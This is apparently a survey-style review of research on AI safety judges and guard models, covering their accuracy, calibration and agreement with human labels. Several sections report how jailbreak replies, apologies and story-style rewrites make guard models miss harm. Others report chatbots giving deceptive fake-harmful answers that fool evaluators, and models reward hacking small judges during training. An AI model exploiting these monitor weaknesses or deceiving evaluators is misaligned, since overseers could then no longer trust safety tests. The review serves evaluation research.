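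The judges agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23. Two of them used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different prompts, and their kappa was only 0.03. The prompts evidently defined harm in different ways, so the majority vote blends several definitions. The vote also passes on to the encoder any blind spots that most of the judges share.

The researchers kept all replies to the same question together, in either the training or the validation data, so that an encoder could not score well by remembering questions. They then tested the encoders and the panel's judges on 42,899 replies from four recent chatbots. The prompts came from JailbreakBench and AILuminate, two benchmarks they had not used in training.

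| Judge | F1 | Precision | Miss rate | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AILuminate prompt | 0.77 | 0.74 | 21% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SorryBench prompt | 0.71 | 0.59 | 11% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, JailbreakBench prompt | 0.62 | 0.78 | 49% | 3.1% |
| Ettin encoder, 150 million parameters | 0.55 | 0.52 | 42% | 4.8% |
| Ettin encoder, 400 million parameters | 0.45 | 0.30 | 15% | 13.4% |
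| Llama Guard 4 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 66% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, general safety prompt | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1% | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 55% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, StrongReject prompt | 0.29 | 0.17 | 10% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost model from 2024, beat both encoders and the two judges built on the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The Haiku judges rarely missed a harmful reply, but each flagged about a quarter of all replies. This high flag rate is probably due more to their prompts than to the model, since a broad definition of harm will make any model flag more. The study cannot confirm this because it did not test either model with the other's prompts.

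The two encoders are about equally good at ranking replies, despite their different results in the table. The probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one was 0.94 for the smaller encoder and 0.93 for the larger. The larger encoder misses fewer harmful replies mainly because its threshold makes it flag nearly three times as many replies.

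This also casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. In one type of disguised conversation, the harmful purpose is split among several innocent-looking questions. The smaller encoder missed 51% of the harmful replies in these conversations and the larger one missed 12%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but to show that, they would have to compare the encoders at the same false alarm rate. Both encoders were also given only the final question and reply, so neither could use the earlier questions to detect the harmful purpose.

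### What the held-out labels measure

According to Jeon and colleagues, each reply in the test got the same label as its prompt, so every reply to a harmful request counts as harmful, even a refusal. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and most of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts are meant to provoke harmful replies. A large majority of the test replies should therefore count as harmful.

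The results imply a very different number, because the share of harmful replies follows from each judge's figures:

share harmful = share flagged × precision / recall

For the GPT-4o-mini judge, this is 7.3% × 0.585 / 0.888, or 4.8%. The values for the nine judges in the table range from 4.3% to 4.8%, and seven of them are 4.8%. The 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests alone would make up about 7% of the replies, so the inherited labels cannot have produced these scores.

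The researchers more likely scored the judges against labels for the replies themselves, and those labels may have been the panel's own majority verdicts. All seven judges have a precision of exactly 1 on a smaller test set of clear-cut cases, which contains only replies that no judge flagged or that at least five of the seven did. Majority-verdict labels would guarantee this result, while labels from another source would be very unlikely to produce it. The full test is also consistent with this explanation, since its recall figures imply that an average of 4.9 of the seven judges flagged each harmful reply.

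If this is right, the table measures agreement with the panel instead of with people. The prompted judges and both versions of Llama Guard were scored against verdicts they had helped to produce, and the encoders had learned to imitate those verdicts. The experiment would still show that a small encoder can reproduce a panel's verdicts moderately well on unfamiliar prompts. But it could not show that the encoders catch more real harm than Llama Guard, and the miss rates of 42% and 15% could be far from the true rates. People would have to label a sample of the replies to find out.

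Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limit the encoders more than their design does, because the encoders' F1 rose to at least 0.80 on the clear-cut cases. However, F1 for one of the Haiku judges rose from 0.32 to 0.999 on the same cases with no new training. Leaving out disputed replies makes the test easier for almost any judge.

The researchers also trained encoders on only the clear-cut examples, about 307,000 of the 563,216. On the clear-cut test cases, this gave higher F1 scores than training on the full set: 0.90 instead of 0.85 for the larger encoder, and 0.85 instead of 0.80 for the smaller one. It is unknown whether this also helps on disputed cases, which a live filter would have to decide too.

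The speed measurements do not depend on the labels. On a machine with eight graphics processors, the typical delay for a single conversation was 16 milliseconds with the smaller encoder, 20 with the larger and 917 with Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. At the highest speeds measured, and at the $22.03 an hour the researchers assumed, processing a million conversations would cost about $25 with the smaller encoder and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4.

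That gap would probably be smaller in a well-run system. Processing several conversations at once nearly quadrupled the smaller encoder's speed but raised Llama Guard's by only 19%, which suggests the software was using the hardware poorly. The researchers did not measure the prompted judges' delay.

They recommend encoders as a first filter before a more expensive judge. The larger encoder's threshold suits that role better, although it would send 13% of these replies to the next stage. The smaller encoder would need a lower threshold than the one tested.

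### A small encoder against large guard models

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder with larger guard models on established benchmarks. The encoder's input lists each question, such as whether a prompt is safe, and the allowed answers, followed by the message. A marker precedes each answer, and the encoder's representation of that marker depends on both the answer and the message. A small network turns each representation into a score.

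The model can decide in one pass whether a text is safe, whether a reply is a refusal, which of 14 kinds of harm is present and which of 11 kinds of jailbreak a prompt uses. A developer can leave out any of these questions. The tests do not cover new kinds of harm, so they do not show that the model can apply an unfamiliar policy.

Zaratiana and colleagues trained the model on WildGuardTrain, a collection of prompts and replies with safety labels, and had GPT-4.1 add labels for the kinds of harm and jailbreak. They report average F1 as a percentage on five sets of prompts and four sets of replies. The last column leaves out SafeRLHF, one of the reply sets.

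| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Replies | Replies without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

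On prompts, GLiGuard's average is within 1.7 points of the best. WildGuard, which was trained on the same collection and is 23 times larger, leads it by only 0.3 points. The researchers chose GLiGuard's rule for combining its answers by comparing averages on these same benchmarks, but that choice added only 0.7 points.

GLiGuard's average on replies is raised considerably by SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5 and the next-best model scored 70.5. Without that set, it falls more than six points behind Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. It did worst on XSTest, which contains many harmless items that look harmful, scoring 74.3 compared with WildGuard's 94.7. That gap matters for a company whose traffic is almost all harmless.

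ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, came last on both averages despite being the largest. Two smaller versions, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, also had F1 scores of only about 0.16 on Jeon and colleagues' clear-cut cases. Training data and the definition of harm matter more than size in these comparisons. A guard model trained under one company's policy can score badly on a benchmark based on another, even if it applies its own policy well.

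Speed depends heavily on how much a judge writes. For a text of 64 tokens, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard took 426. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was no faster than the 8-billion one. ShieldGemma is more than three times as large as either version but took only 85 milliseconds, because it writes a single "yes" or "no". A company that already has a good decoder could therefore remove much of the delay by shortening the verdict.

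Zaratiana and colleagues also read a sample of GLiGuard's errors on prompts. Many false alarms came from words that sound dangerous out of context. The model flagged "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and "Like a gun?" as violence. It also missed some harmful requests placed inside long fictional stories.

Other apparent errors came from questionable labels. One benchmark labels a request to find a hit man as safe. Another labels "Are you doing well today?" as unsafe, because it came from a conversation that was unsafe as a whole. Differences of one or two points between guard models may therefore be due to the labels as much as to the models.

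### A fine-tuned judge that reads the policy

A fine-tuned judge usually applies the rules used to label its training data, and some guard models keep applying those rules even when the prompt gives different ones. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to avoid this by reasoning from the policy in its input.

The gpt-oss-safeguard model is not small by the definition used here. Its smaller version has 21 billion parameters, of which only 3.6 billion are active at a time, according to Microsoft Azure's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. This reduces the computation for each token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.

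OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each judge received several policies at once and got credit for an item only if it was right under all of them. Fine-tuning the 20b model to apply policies raised its score from 32.1% to 43.6%. GPT-5 with reasoning, a much more capable model, scored 43.2%, but the fine-tuned 20b model still got more than half of the items wrong under at least one policy.

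On a public moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, the 20b version of gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 82.9%, up from 78.7% before fine-tuning. GLiGuard scored 69.0% on that set, its lowest result on any prompt benchmark. The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard because it received OpenAI's own safety policies, while GLiGuard had only short labels from a different scheme, but the ability to read a policy is also a practical advantage for a judge.

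The report says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for complex risks where accuracy matters most. It gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The claim is credible, though, because OpenAI was describing a weakness of its own product.

OpenAI recommends the policy-reading model when a harm is new or changing, when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when a developer has too few examples to train one. It also suits work where a good explanation matters more than a fast answer. A company could start with such a model when a new kind of abuse appears, collect human-checked labels, and train a small classifier once it has enough.

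### Unfamiliar tasks, questions and writers

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning that fine-tuned judges learn narrowly. They tested four judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all trained to rate or compare chatbot answers. Each did well on its own developers' test. JudgeLM, for example, agreed with the labels on 82% of its test items, compared with 84% for GPT-4.

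The judges did much worse on other tasks. Prometheus, which had learned to grade single answers, chose the better of two answers only 25% of the time on JudgeLM's test. Grading each answer separately and comparing the grades raised that to 54%. On sets of answer pairs where the worse answer was longer or better written, the four judges were right 17% to 47% of the time, mostly well below chance. GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time.

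The fine-tuned judges were also weak at judging safety. The three that could compare answers picked the safer one in 57% to 87% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 99%. Changing the instructions did not help much. Auto-J, one of the four judges, detected toxic messages with about 87% accuracy whether its prompt asked about toxicity or contained only its original general instructions.

Huang and colleagues trained three new judges on the same data. Two used the same 7-billion-parameter model, but one generated text and the other output only a label. The third was an encoder about a twentieth of the size. All three had similar accuracy on three of the four test sets. The encoder was less accurate than the others on the remaining set, possibly because it could read only 512 tokens. On the two sets the researchers examined more closely, the three judges' verdicts were much more similar to one another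 than to GPT-4's.

The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had turned the general-purpose models into "task-specific classifiers". If so, a company that needs one fixed kind of verdict gains little from a large decoder, and it cannot expect a fine-tuned decoder to keep the original model's ability to follow new instructions.

Huang and colleagues also tried to detect which items a fine-tuned judge could not judge reliably. They measured how uncertain the judge was about its output and subtracted the uncertainty of the same model before fine-tuning. When GPT-4 judged the half of the items where confidence was lowest, JudgeLM's accuracy on the safety comparisons rose from 83% to 96%.

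Those four judges are now old, but newer models have similar trouble. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, fine-tuned three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the correct answer from a pair. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker chatbots and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. The questions came from mathematics competitions and a broad set of academic subjects.

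On the mathematics questions, every judge trained on weaker chatbots' answers was less accurate on answers from stronger chatbots. This may be partly because stronger chatbots' mistakes are harder to spot. But nearly all the judges trained on stronger chatbots' answers did worse on those from weaker chatbots, so the judges were also relying on patterns in the writing they had seen in training.

Training judges on answers from the stronger chatbots improved their accuracy on such answers by up to 7.6 percentage points. Their accuracy on the weaker chatbots' answers fell little and sometimes rose. For two of the three models, continuing to train an existing judge on the new answers worked about as well as starting the training over.

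Most judges also lost accuracy on questions they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from the same chatbots. A benchmark that reuses prompts from a guard model's training data, even with new replies, will therefore make the model look more general than it is.

These experiments had answer keys and did not involve harm, but guard models face the same kinds of change whenever a company updates its chatbot or users bring up new subjects. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that guard models scored 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on 145 newly written prompts than on prompts from public collections.

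Part of that drop comes from the mix of prompts. The new set was 93% harmful, while the public ones included hundreds of harmless conversations that almost any lenient judge gets right. Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters fell by 26 points, but it caught only 22% of harmful prompts in the whole study, so it had little ability to detect them in the first place. Qwen3Guard seems to have a real problem with the new prompts. It caught 82% of harmful prompts overall but was right on only 34% of the new ones. The public prompts may have been in its training data, or the new ones may have been harder.

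### Reading a model's activations

A judge can also use a small model's activations instead of its written output. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token in a text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from these numbers without changing the model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a system of this kind called INSPECTOR. It works in four steps:

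1. A chatbot answers mathematics and science questions, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as logic and fluency.
2. A small model reads the same grading prompt, and the system records the activations in each layer.
3. The system combines the activations across the text, usually by averaging them, and compresses the result to 50 numbers per layer.
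4. A simple classifier learns to predict DeepSeek's scores, or only whether a score is at least 4. The system keeps the layers and settings that work best.

With Qwen3-1.7B, the probes separated high scores from low ones with an F1 between 68% and 96%, compared with 35% to 70% when the same model wrote its verdicts. Li and colleagues infer that small models can recognise quality better than they can express it, because judging requires less ability than writing. If that also holds for recognising harm, a company could get a better judge from a small model without paying for any written output.

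The evidence for this is still limited. The researchers kept equal numbers of each score, which left few examples for qualities where low scores were rare, and one test set had only 17 items. They also treated DeepSeek's scores as the correct answers without having humans check them, so the probes may have learned DeepSeek's preferences as well as real differences in quality.

The probes also failed to generalize. When Li and colleagues trained them on one collection of mathematics problems and tested them on another, the F1 for high and low scores fell to between 24% and 63%. This is far lower than the original results, though they describe it as comparable. With equal numbers of the five scores, a judge that called every answer "low" would get an F1 of 45%. Five of the ten results were below that, and a sixth matched it.

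It can be hard to tell what a small judge has learned. One example is a scoring model built on Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on roughly 1,800 code examples with a target score of 100 for insecure code and 0 for secure code. The model then scored answers to everyday safety questions, such as whether deli meat is safe during pregnancy. The answers came from two versions of Gemma 3 12B, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on secure code.

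The 2-billion-parameter judge could tell the two versions apart slightly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both similarly low scores for bad behaviour. This is surprising because the smaller judge was trained only on code. But its training examples came from the same collection used to change the two chatbots, so it may have learned to detect traces of that collection instead of bad behaviour in general. An earlier judge, trained on medical advice, reacted to any sign of fine-tuning. Even within its own subject, the code-trained judge passed a dangerous programming command that did not appear in its training examples.

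## Human audits of judges on unusual and manipulated text

Replies to jailbreaks often differ greatly from a guard model's training examples. When people labelled thousands of such replies, four guard models matched the human labels only slightly more often than chance. Those replies were much harder to judge than ordinary traffic, so the result matters more for safety tests than for everyday filtering. Other studies found that an apology or a change of style affects judges' verdicts, and that a model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

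### An audit of replies to jailbreaks

Developers often check a safety judge against human labels on one fixed set of examples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether the results still hold when an attack distorts a chatbot's writing, when the text comes from a chatbot with a different writing style, and when the subject is harder to judge. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

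The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight chatbots with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and with four kinds of attack. People scored 6,642 of the replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled just over a third of the replies themselves and hired people who had passed a short test to label the rest. In a check of 90 assignments, 95% of the labels agreed on whether the reply was harmful.

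The judges were Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and a 13-billion-parameter classifier made for HarmBench. For the main comparison, the researchers chose 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pairing of chatbot and attack, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy across all requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

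Accuracy depended on which model wrote the reply. When the researchers made the harmful requests directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Overall, replies from the smaller chatbots were slightly harder to judge.

Choosing a different threshold would not have solved the problem. The researchers also measured how often a judge scores a harmful reply above a harmless one (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and chance is 0.5.

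Agreement among the judges was no guarantee either. The researchers measured it with a concordance score:

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that flag a reply. With four judges, S is 1 if all of them agree, 0.19 if three do and 0 if they split evenly. On several requests the average S was close to 1 even though the judges consistently contradicted the human labels. A company that sends people only the items the judges disagree on would miss these errors.

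The researchers released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 replies that at most one of the four judges got right. To check whether such replies are hard for judges in general, they selected replies using three judges and tested the fourth. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% overall to 30% on replies that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed at about 59%.

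They also released ReliableBench, which contains the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, with an average accuracy of 70%. The researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and measure the improvement, so the improvement may be smaller on new replies. A test limited to these requests also leaves out the subjects on which judges most need checking.

### Why the replies were so hard

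The researchers first filtered the replies with another fine-tuned judge, StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). People then labelled only the replies it flagged. This saved a great deal of work, because most attack attempts fail and many produce plain refusals.

StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 replies as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful, so it was wrong about nearly four in five. The paper's text gives 78% for those 1,437 replies, but it has swapped the two percentages.

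Filtering in this way can make a useful judge look little better than chance. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and one judge flags 80 of the harmful replies and 300 of the harmless ones. A second judge flags 72 of those 80 and 240 of those 300, and nothing else. The second judge is 97% accurate on all 10,000 replies. But on a balanced sample of the replies the first judge flagged, it flags 90% of the harmful replies and clears only 20% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 55%.

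These numbers are invented, but two of the audited judges did much better on replies that no judge had filtered. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that the HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate on 596 human-labelled replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured 83% for the same classifier and 92% for Llama Guard 3 on a balanced set of 100 replies. Both tests may overstate the judges' accuracy. Gao used the validation set that HarmBench's developers had made for their classifier, and Eiras and colleagues suspect that some judges had trained on data similar to their test set.

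The audit is most relevant to research on attacks, where every reported success is a reply that some judge has flagged. It is also relevant to cascades in which one guard model rechecks another's flags. The four judges were poor at clearing StrongREJECT's false alarms, so adding a second guard model may not remove most of the first one's false alarms. The audit provides little evidence about how often judges miss harmful replies in ordinary traffic, because the labellers never saw the harmful replies that StrongREJECT failed to flag.

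It also tested no large general-purpose model and no current prompted judge, so it cannot show whether larger judges would have done better. Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small prompted judges, but all three are fairly old.

| Judge | Miss rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, 13 billion parameters | 2.6% | 83.5% | 90.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.2% | 81.0% | 77.2% |
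| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6% | 94.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.1% | 88.9% | 57.1% |

A judge that passed everything would have been about 55% accurate, so Qwen2.5-3B was barely useful. Size does not explain the ranking of the prompted judges, since Phi-3.5-mini is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B and missed far less. Gao used one short, untuned prompt for all three, so a better prompt might reduce the misses. Zhang (2026) found in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* that even with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, rewording the prompt changed the measured rate of harm by up to 24 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was best.

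### Correcting reported attack success

Researchers usually count an attack as successful on a request if a judge flags at least one reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

If a judge puts an attack's success rate at 80% and only a quarter of its flags are right, the corrected rate is 20%. In one of the paper's comparisons, the Best-of-N attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts, appeared the most successful before this correction and was the least successful after it.

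This correction can only lower the success rate, because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed. To get the true share of harmful replies, researchers would also have to divide the corrected rate by recall. With a recall of 50%, a corrected rate of 20% would become 40%. The audit cannot measure recall, since people labelled only flagged replies. Precision also varies between attacks and chatbots, so a fair comparison needs human labels for each combination.

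The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies to a request before treating the attack as a success. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, one flag gives a 22% chance that the attack has worked at least once. Five flags give 71% and ten give 92%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a judge that misjudges one reply is likely to misjudge similar ones.

### Apologies and changes of style

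Judges can also go wrong when nobody is trying to deceive them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two replies was safer, or whether they were equally safe. In one test, the two replies had the same harmful content and differed only in that one began with an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, and most of the other judges also favoured it.

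A more realistic test compared replies from two different chatbots. The researchers added an apology to every reply from one chatbot and measured how much its win rate changed. They also measured how much the order of the replies mattered. The table gives the size of each effect, in percentage points, for the three model families that included a small judge.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Effect of an apology | Effect of order |
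|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 10 | 29 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 12 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 13 | 15 |

In the Llama and Claude families, the small judge agreed with people less than the large one did and was at least twice as sensitive to apologies. GPT-4o mini was about as good as GPT-4o on both measures. Order affected the small judge more in two families and much less in the third. Longer wording and a closing offer of help changed no judge's results by more than about two points.

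The agreement figures probably understate how well the judges recognised safety, because annotators could choose the better-written reply when both were equally safe, while the judges were instructed to call a tie. The judges are also old models, and newer ones may react differently.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also formed panels that decided by majority vote. The smaller models from the five families agreed with people 70% of the time as a panel, slightly more than any of them did alone, and the larger models reached 71%. Two of the "smaller" models have more than 14 billion parameters. A panel of three larger judges was the least sensitive to wording and order, though apologies and order still affected its decisions. The researchers picked its members after seeing their individual results, partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions, so the panel probably looked better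 than it would on new data.

Eiras and colleagues tested how changes of style affect four guard models. They had another model rewrite 100 replies as lists, news reports or stories, and had people label the new versions. These labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the replies, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the replies seemed to people. Lists made the guard models slightly more accurate, but stories made three of the four miss more harmful replies.

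| Guard model | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False alarm rate, original | False alarm rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each rate is based on 50 replies, so WildGuard's misses rose from one to six. The three judges that missed more also raised fewer false alarms, which means the story style made them more lenient. The study included no large judge, so it cannot show whether larger judges are less affected by changes of style.

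Deliberate attempts to mislead a judge can do more damage than accidental changes of style. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that resistance to such manipulation varies widely with both the prompt template and the judge model.

### Confidence and calibration

These errors would be easier to manage if judges gave their wrong verdicts with low confidence, because a company could send those items to a person. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this with nine guard models and a dozen data sets. They grouped verdicts by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

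calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in a group and N is the total. If a judge assigns 95% confidence to every verdict but only 80% of them are right, its calibration error is 15 percentage points. The guard models' average calibration errors ranged from 14 to 29 points on prompts and from 11 to 28 on replies. Several models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts.

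On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 93% and a calibration error of 35 points. A judge with that F1 is wrong about at most 13% of items, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 of the 35 points. If both figures are right, WildGuard was also often less confident than it should have been.

The researchers also found a possible cause of false alarms. When they replaced chatbots' replies with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank replies an average 63% probability of being safe if the user's prompt was safe and 16% if it was not. A blank reply cannot be harmful, so the model was largely judging the prompt. A judge that relies on the prompt would have had trouble separating compliance from refusal in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where every prompt was harmful. This may help explain Llama Guard 3's poor results there.

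Temperature scaling divides a judge's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It reduced the average calibration error on replies for eight of the nine models, but by no more than about three points. It does not change the order of the scores, so if a company sends the least confident tenth of verdicts to people, human reviewers will see the same items with or without scaling.

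Setting thresholds with human labels, as in the cascade designed by Jung and colleagues, corrects for a judge's overconfidence only while the labeled examples resemble current traffic. Llama Guard 3's F1 score on replies to jailbreaks was 60% for one chatbot and 91% for another, so a company should recheck its thresholds whenever it changes its chatbot. The calibration study did not compare small guard models with large judges.

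### Answers that only sound harmful

Some replies mislead a judge because their content looks harmful but would not work. In 2024, Souly and colleagues warned that jailbreak developers often exaggerate how successful their jailbreaks are. Many apparent successes were "empty", meaning the chatbot did not refuse but gave little real help.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) found that some leading chatbots answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors that make it harmless. These answers fooled every tested judge that read only the output. More capable chatbots wrote more convincing fakes, so the problem may grow as chatbots improve.

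A larger judge may not solve this problem. A third-party summary of *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that judges built on GPT-5 mini also failed, although their prompts were designed to separate useful answers from useless ones. Neither a small judge nor a human reviewer without specialist knowledge can be expected to tell reliably whether a chemical procedure would work.

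A live filter does little harm by blocking a fake answer, but a safety test that counts the same answer as a successful attack makes the chatbot look more dangerous than it is. The precision correction does not remove this error if the human labels ignore whether the advice would work, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

Panfilov and colleagues could detect the fakes with probes that read the chatbot's activations. These probes require access to the chatbot's internals, which outside testers often lack.

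### Training a model on a judge's scores

Training a model on a judge's scores makes the judge's mistakes more frequent. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's replies has a feature that makes the judge score it far too highly. On a test set of the model's replies, this flaw would lower the judge's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

Suppose a judge wrongly gives high scores to replies with a certain feature, and 0.1% of a model's replies have it at first. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If each round doubles the odds of a reply with this feature, such replies will make up about half of the model's output after ten rounds and 97% after fifteen. The judge's error rate will then have risen from 0.1% to 97%, even though the judge hasn't changed. Random errors are much harder to exploit because they are not tied to any feature that a model can learn to produce.

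An attack that uses a judge's feedback to guide its search creates similar pressure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, JailJudge's AUROC on one chatbot's replies was 0.64 for an attack without such feedback and 0.48 for a version with it. Human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed, which suggests the extra searching did not make the replies more harmful. But StrongREJECT had already filtered out replies it scored as harmless, so the labels could not be used to measure how often the attacks turned a refusal into compliance.

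Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly studied the effect of training in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. The small judges then rated the replies of chatbots in training, and the researchers used the reference judge to check whether those chatbots were really improving.

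When chatbots were trained against judges that scored without reasoning, their training scores kept rising while the reference judge's scores began to fall. This happened even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Training against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring produced a chatbot that the reference judge rated highly. Reasoning had made little difference after fine-tuning on an ordinary test of agreement with the reference judge, so that test did not predict which judges would be safe to train on.

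The chatbot's high scores were misleading too, because it had learned to write deceptive replies that both the small judge and the reference judge overrated. With the same kind of reply, the 8-billion-parameter chatbot beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Checking the results with one larger judge would have missed the problem. Reasoning also took a lot of computing power, since the researchers set aside as many graphics processors for the judge as for training the chatbot.

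A more accurate judge can delay the damage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts, with gpt-oss-120b, which agreed on 92%. A model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best score of 0.293 at step 200, while one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316. The reference panel again consisted of models, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes that they shared with gpt-oss-120b.

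Leniency is a particular danger when a judge is used for training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed checking programs while an exact program measured the true result. Training against one overly lenient checker made the true result worse in every repeated run, and training against another made it worse still. Several small judges in earlier experiments were also too lenient, so they may be risky to use in training.

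A company can test for this before a full training run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in a judge so researchers can see how training exploits them. During real training, people should regularly label a random sample of the newest replies, including those with the highest scores. A small judge's accuracy on replies from before training does not show how accurate it is on these newer ones. If the judge's scores rise while human ratings do not, the company should stop using the judge or replace it.

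## Tests across languages

A judge that works well in English may work badly in other languages. It should give the same verdict on a message in every language, and its verdicts should match those of native speakers. A judge that passes every message meets the first requirement but catches no harm. The best large models are now very consistent across languages, at least when they mark exam answers, but small guard models still miss much more harm in some languages than in others.

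### The same content in different languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge the same content in several languages. The five tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics and translation, and together covered 25 languages. The paper reports an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 between a judge's verdicts in different languages, but its detailed results are lower, averaging 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, averaging 0.34 on yes-or-no verdicts.

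Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, which have little text for models to learn from. On mathematics problems, the kappa between verdicts in English and Telugu was as low as 0.002.

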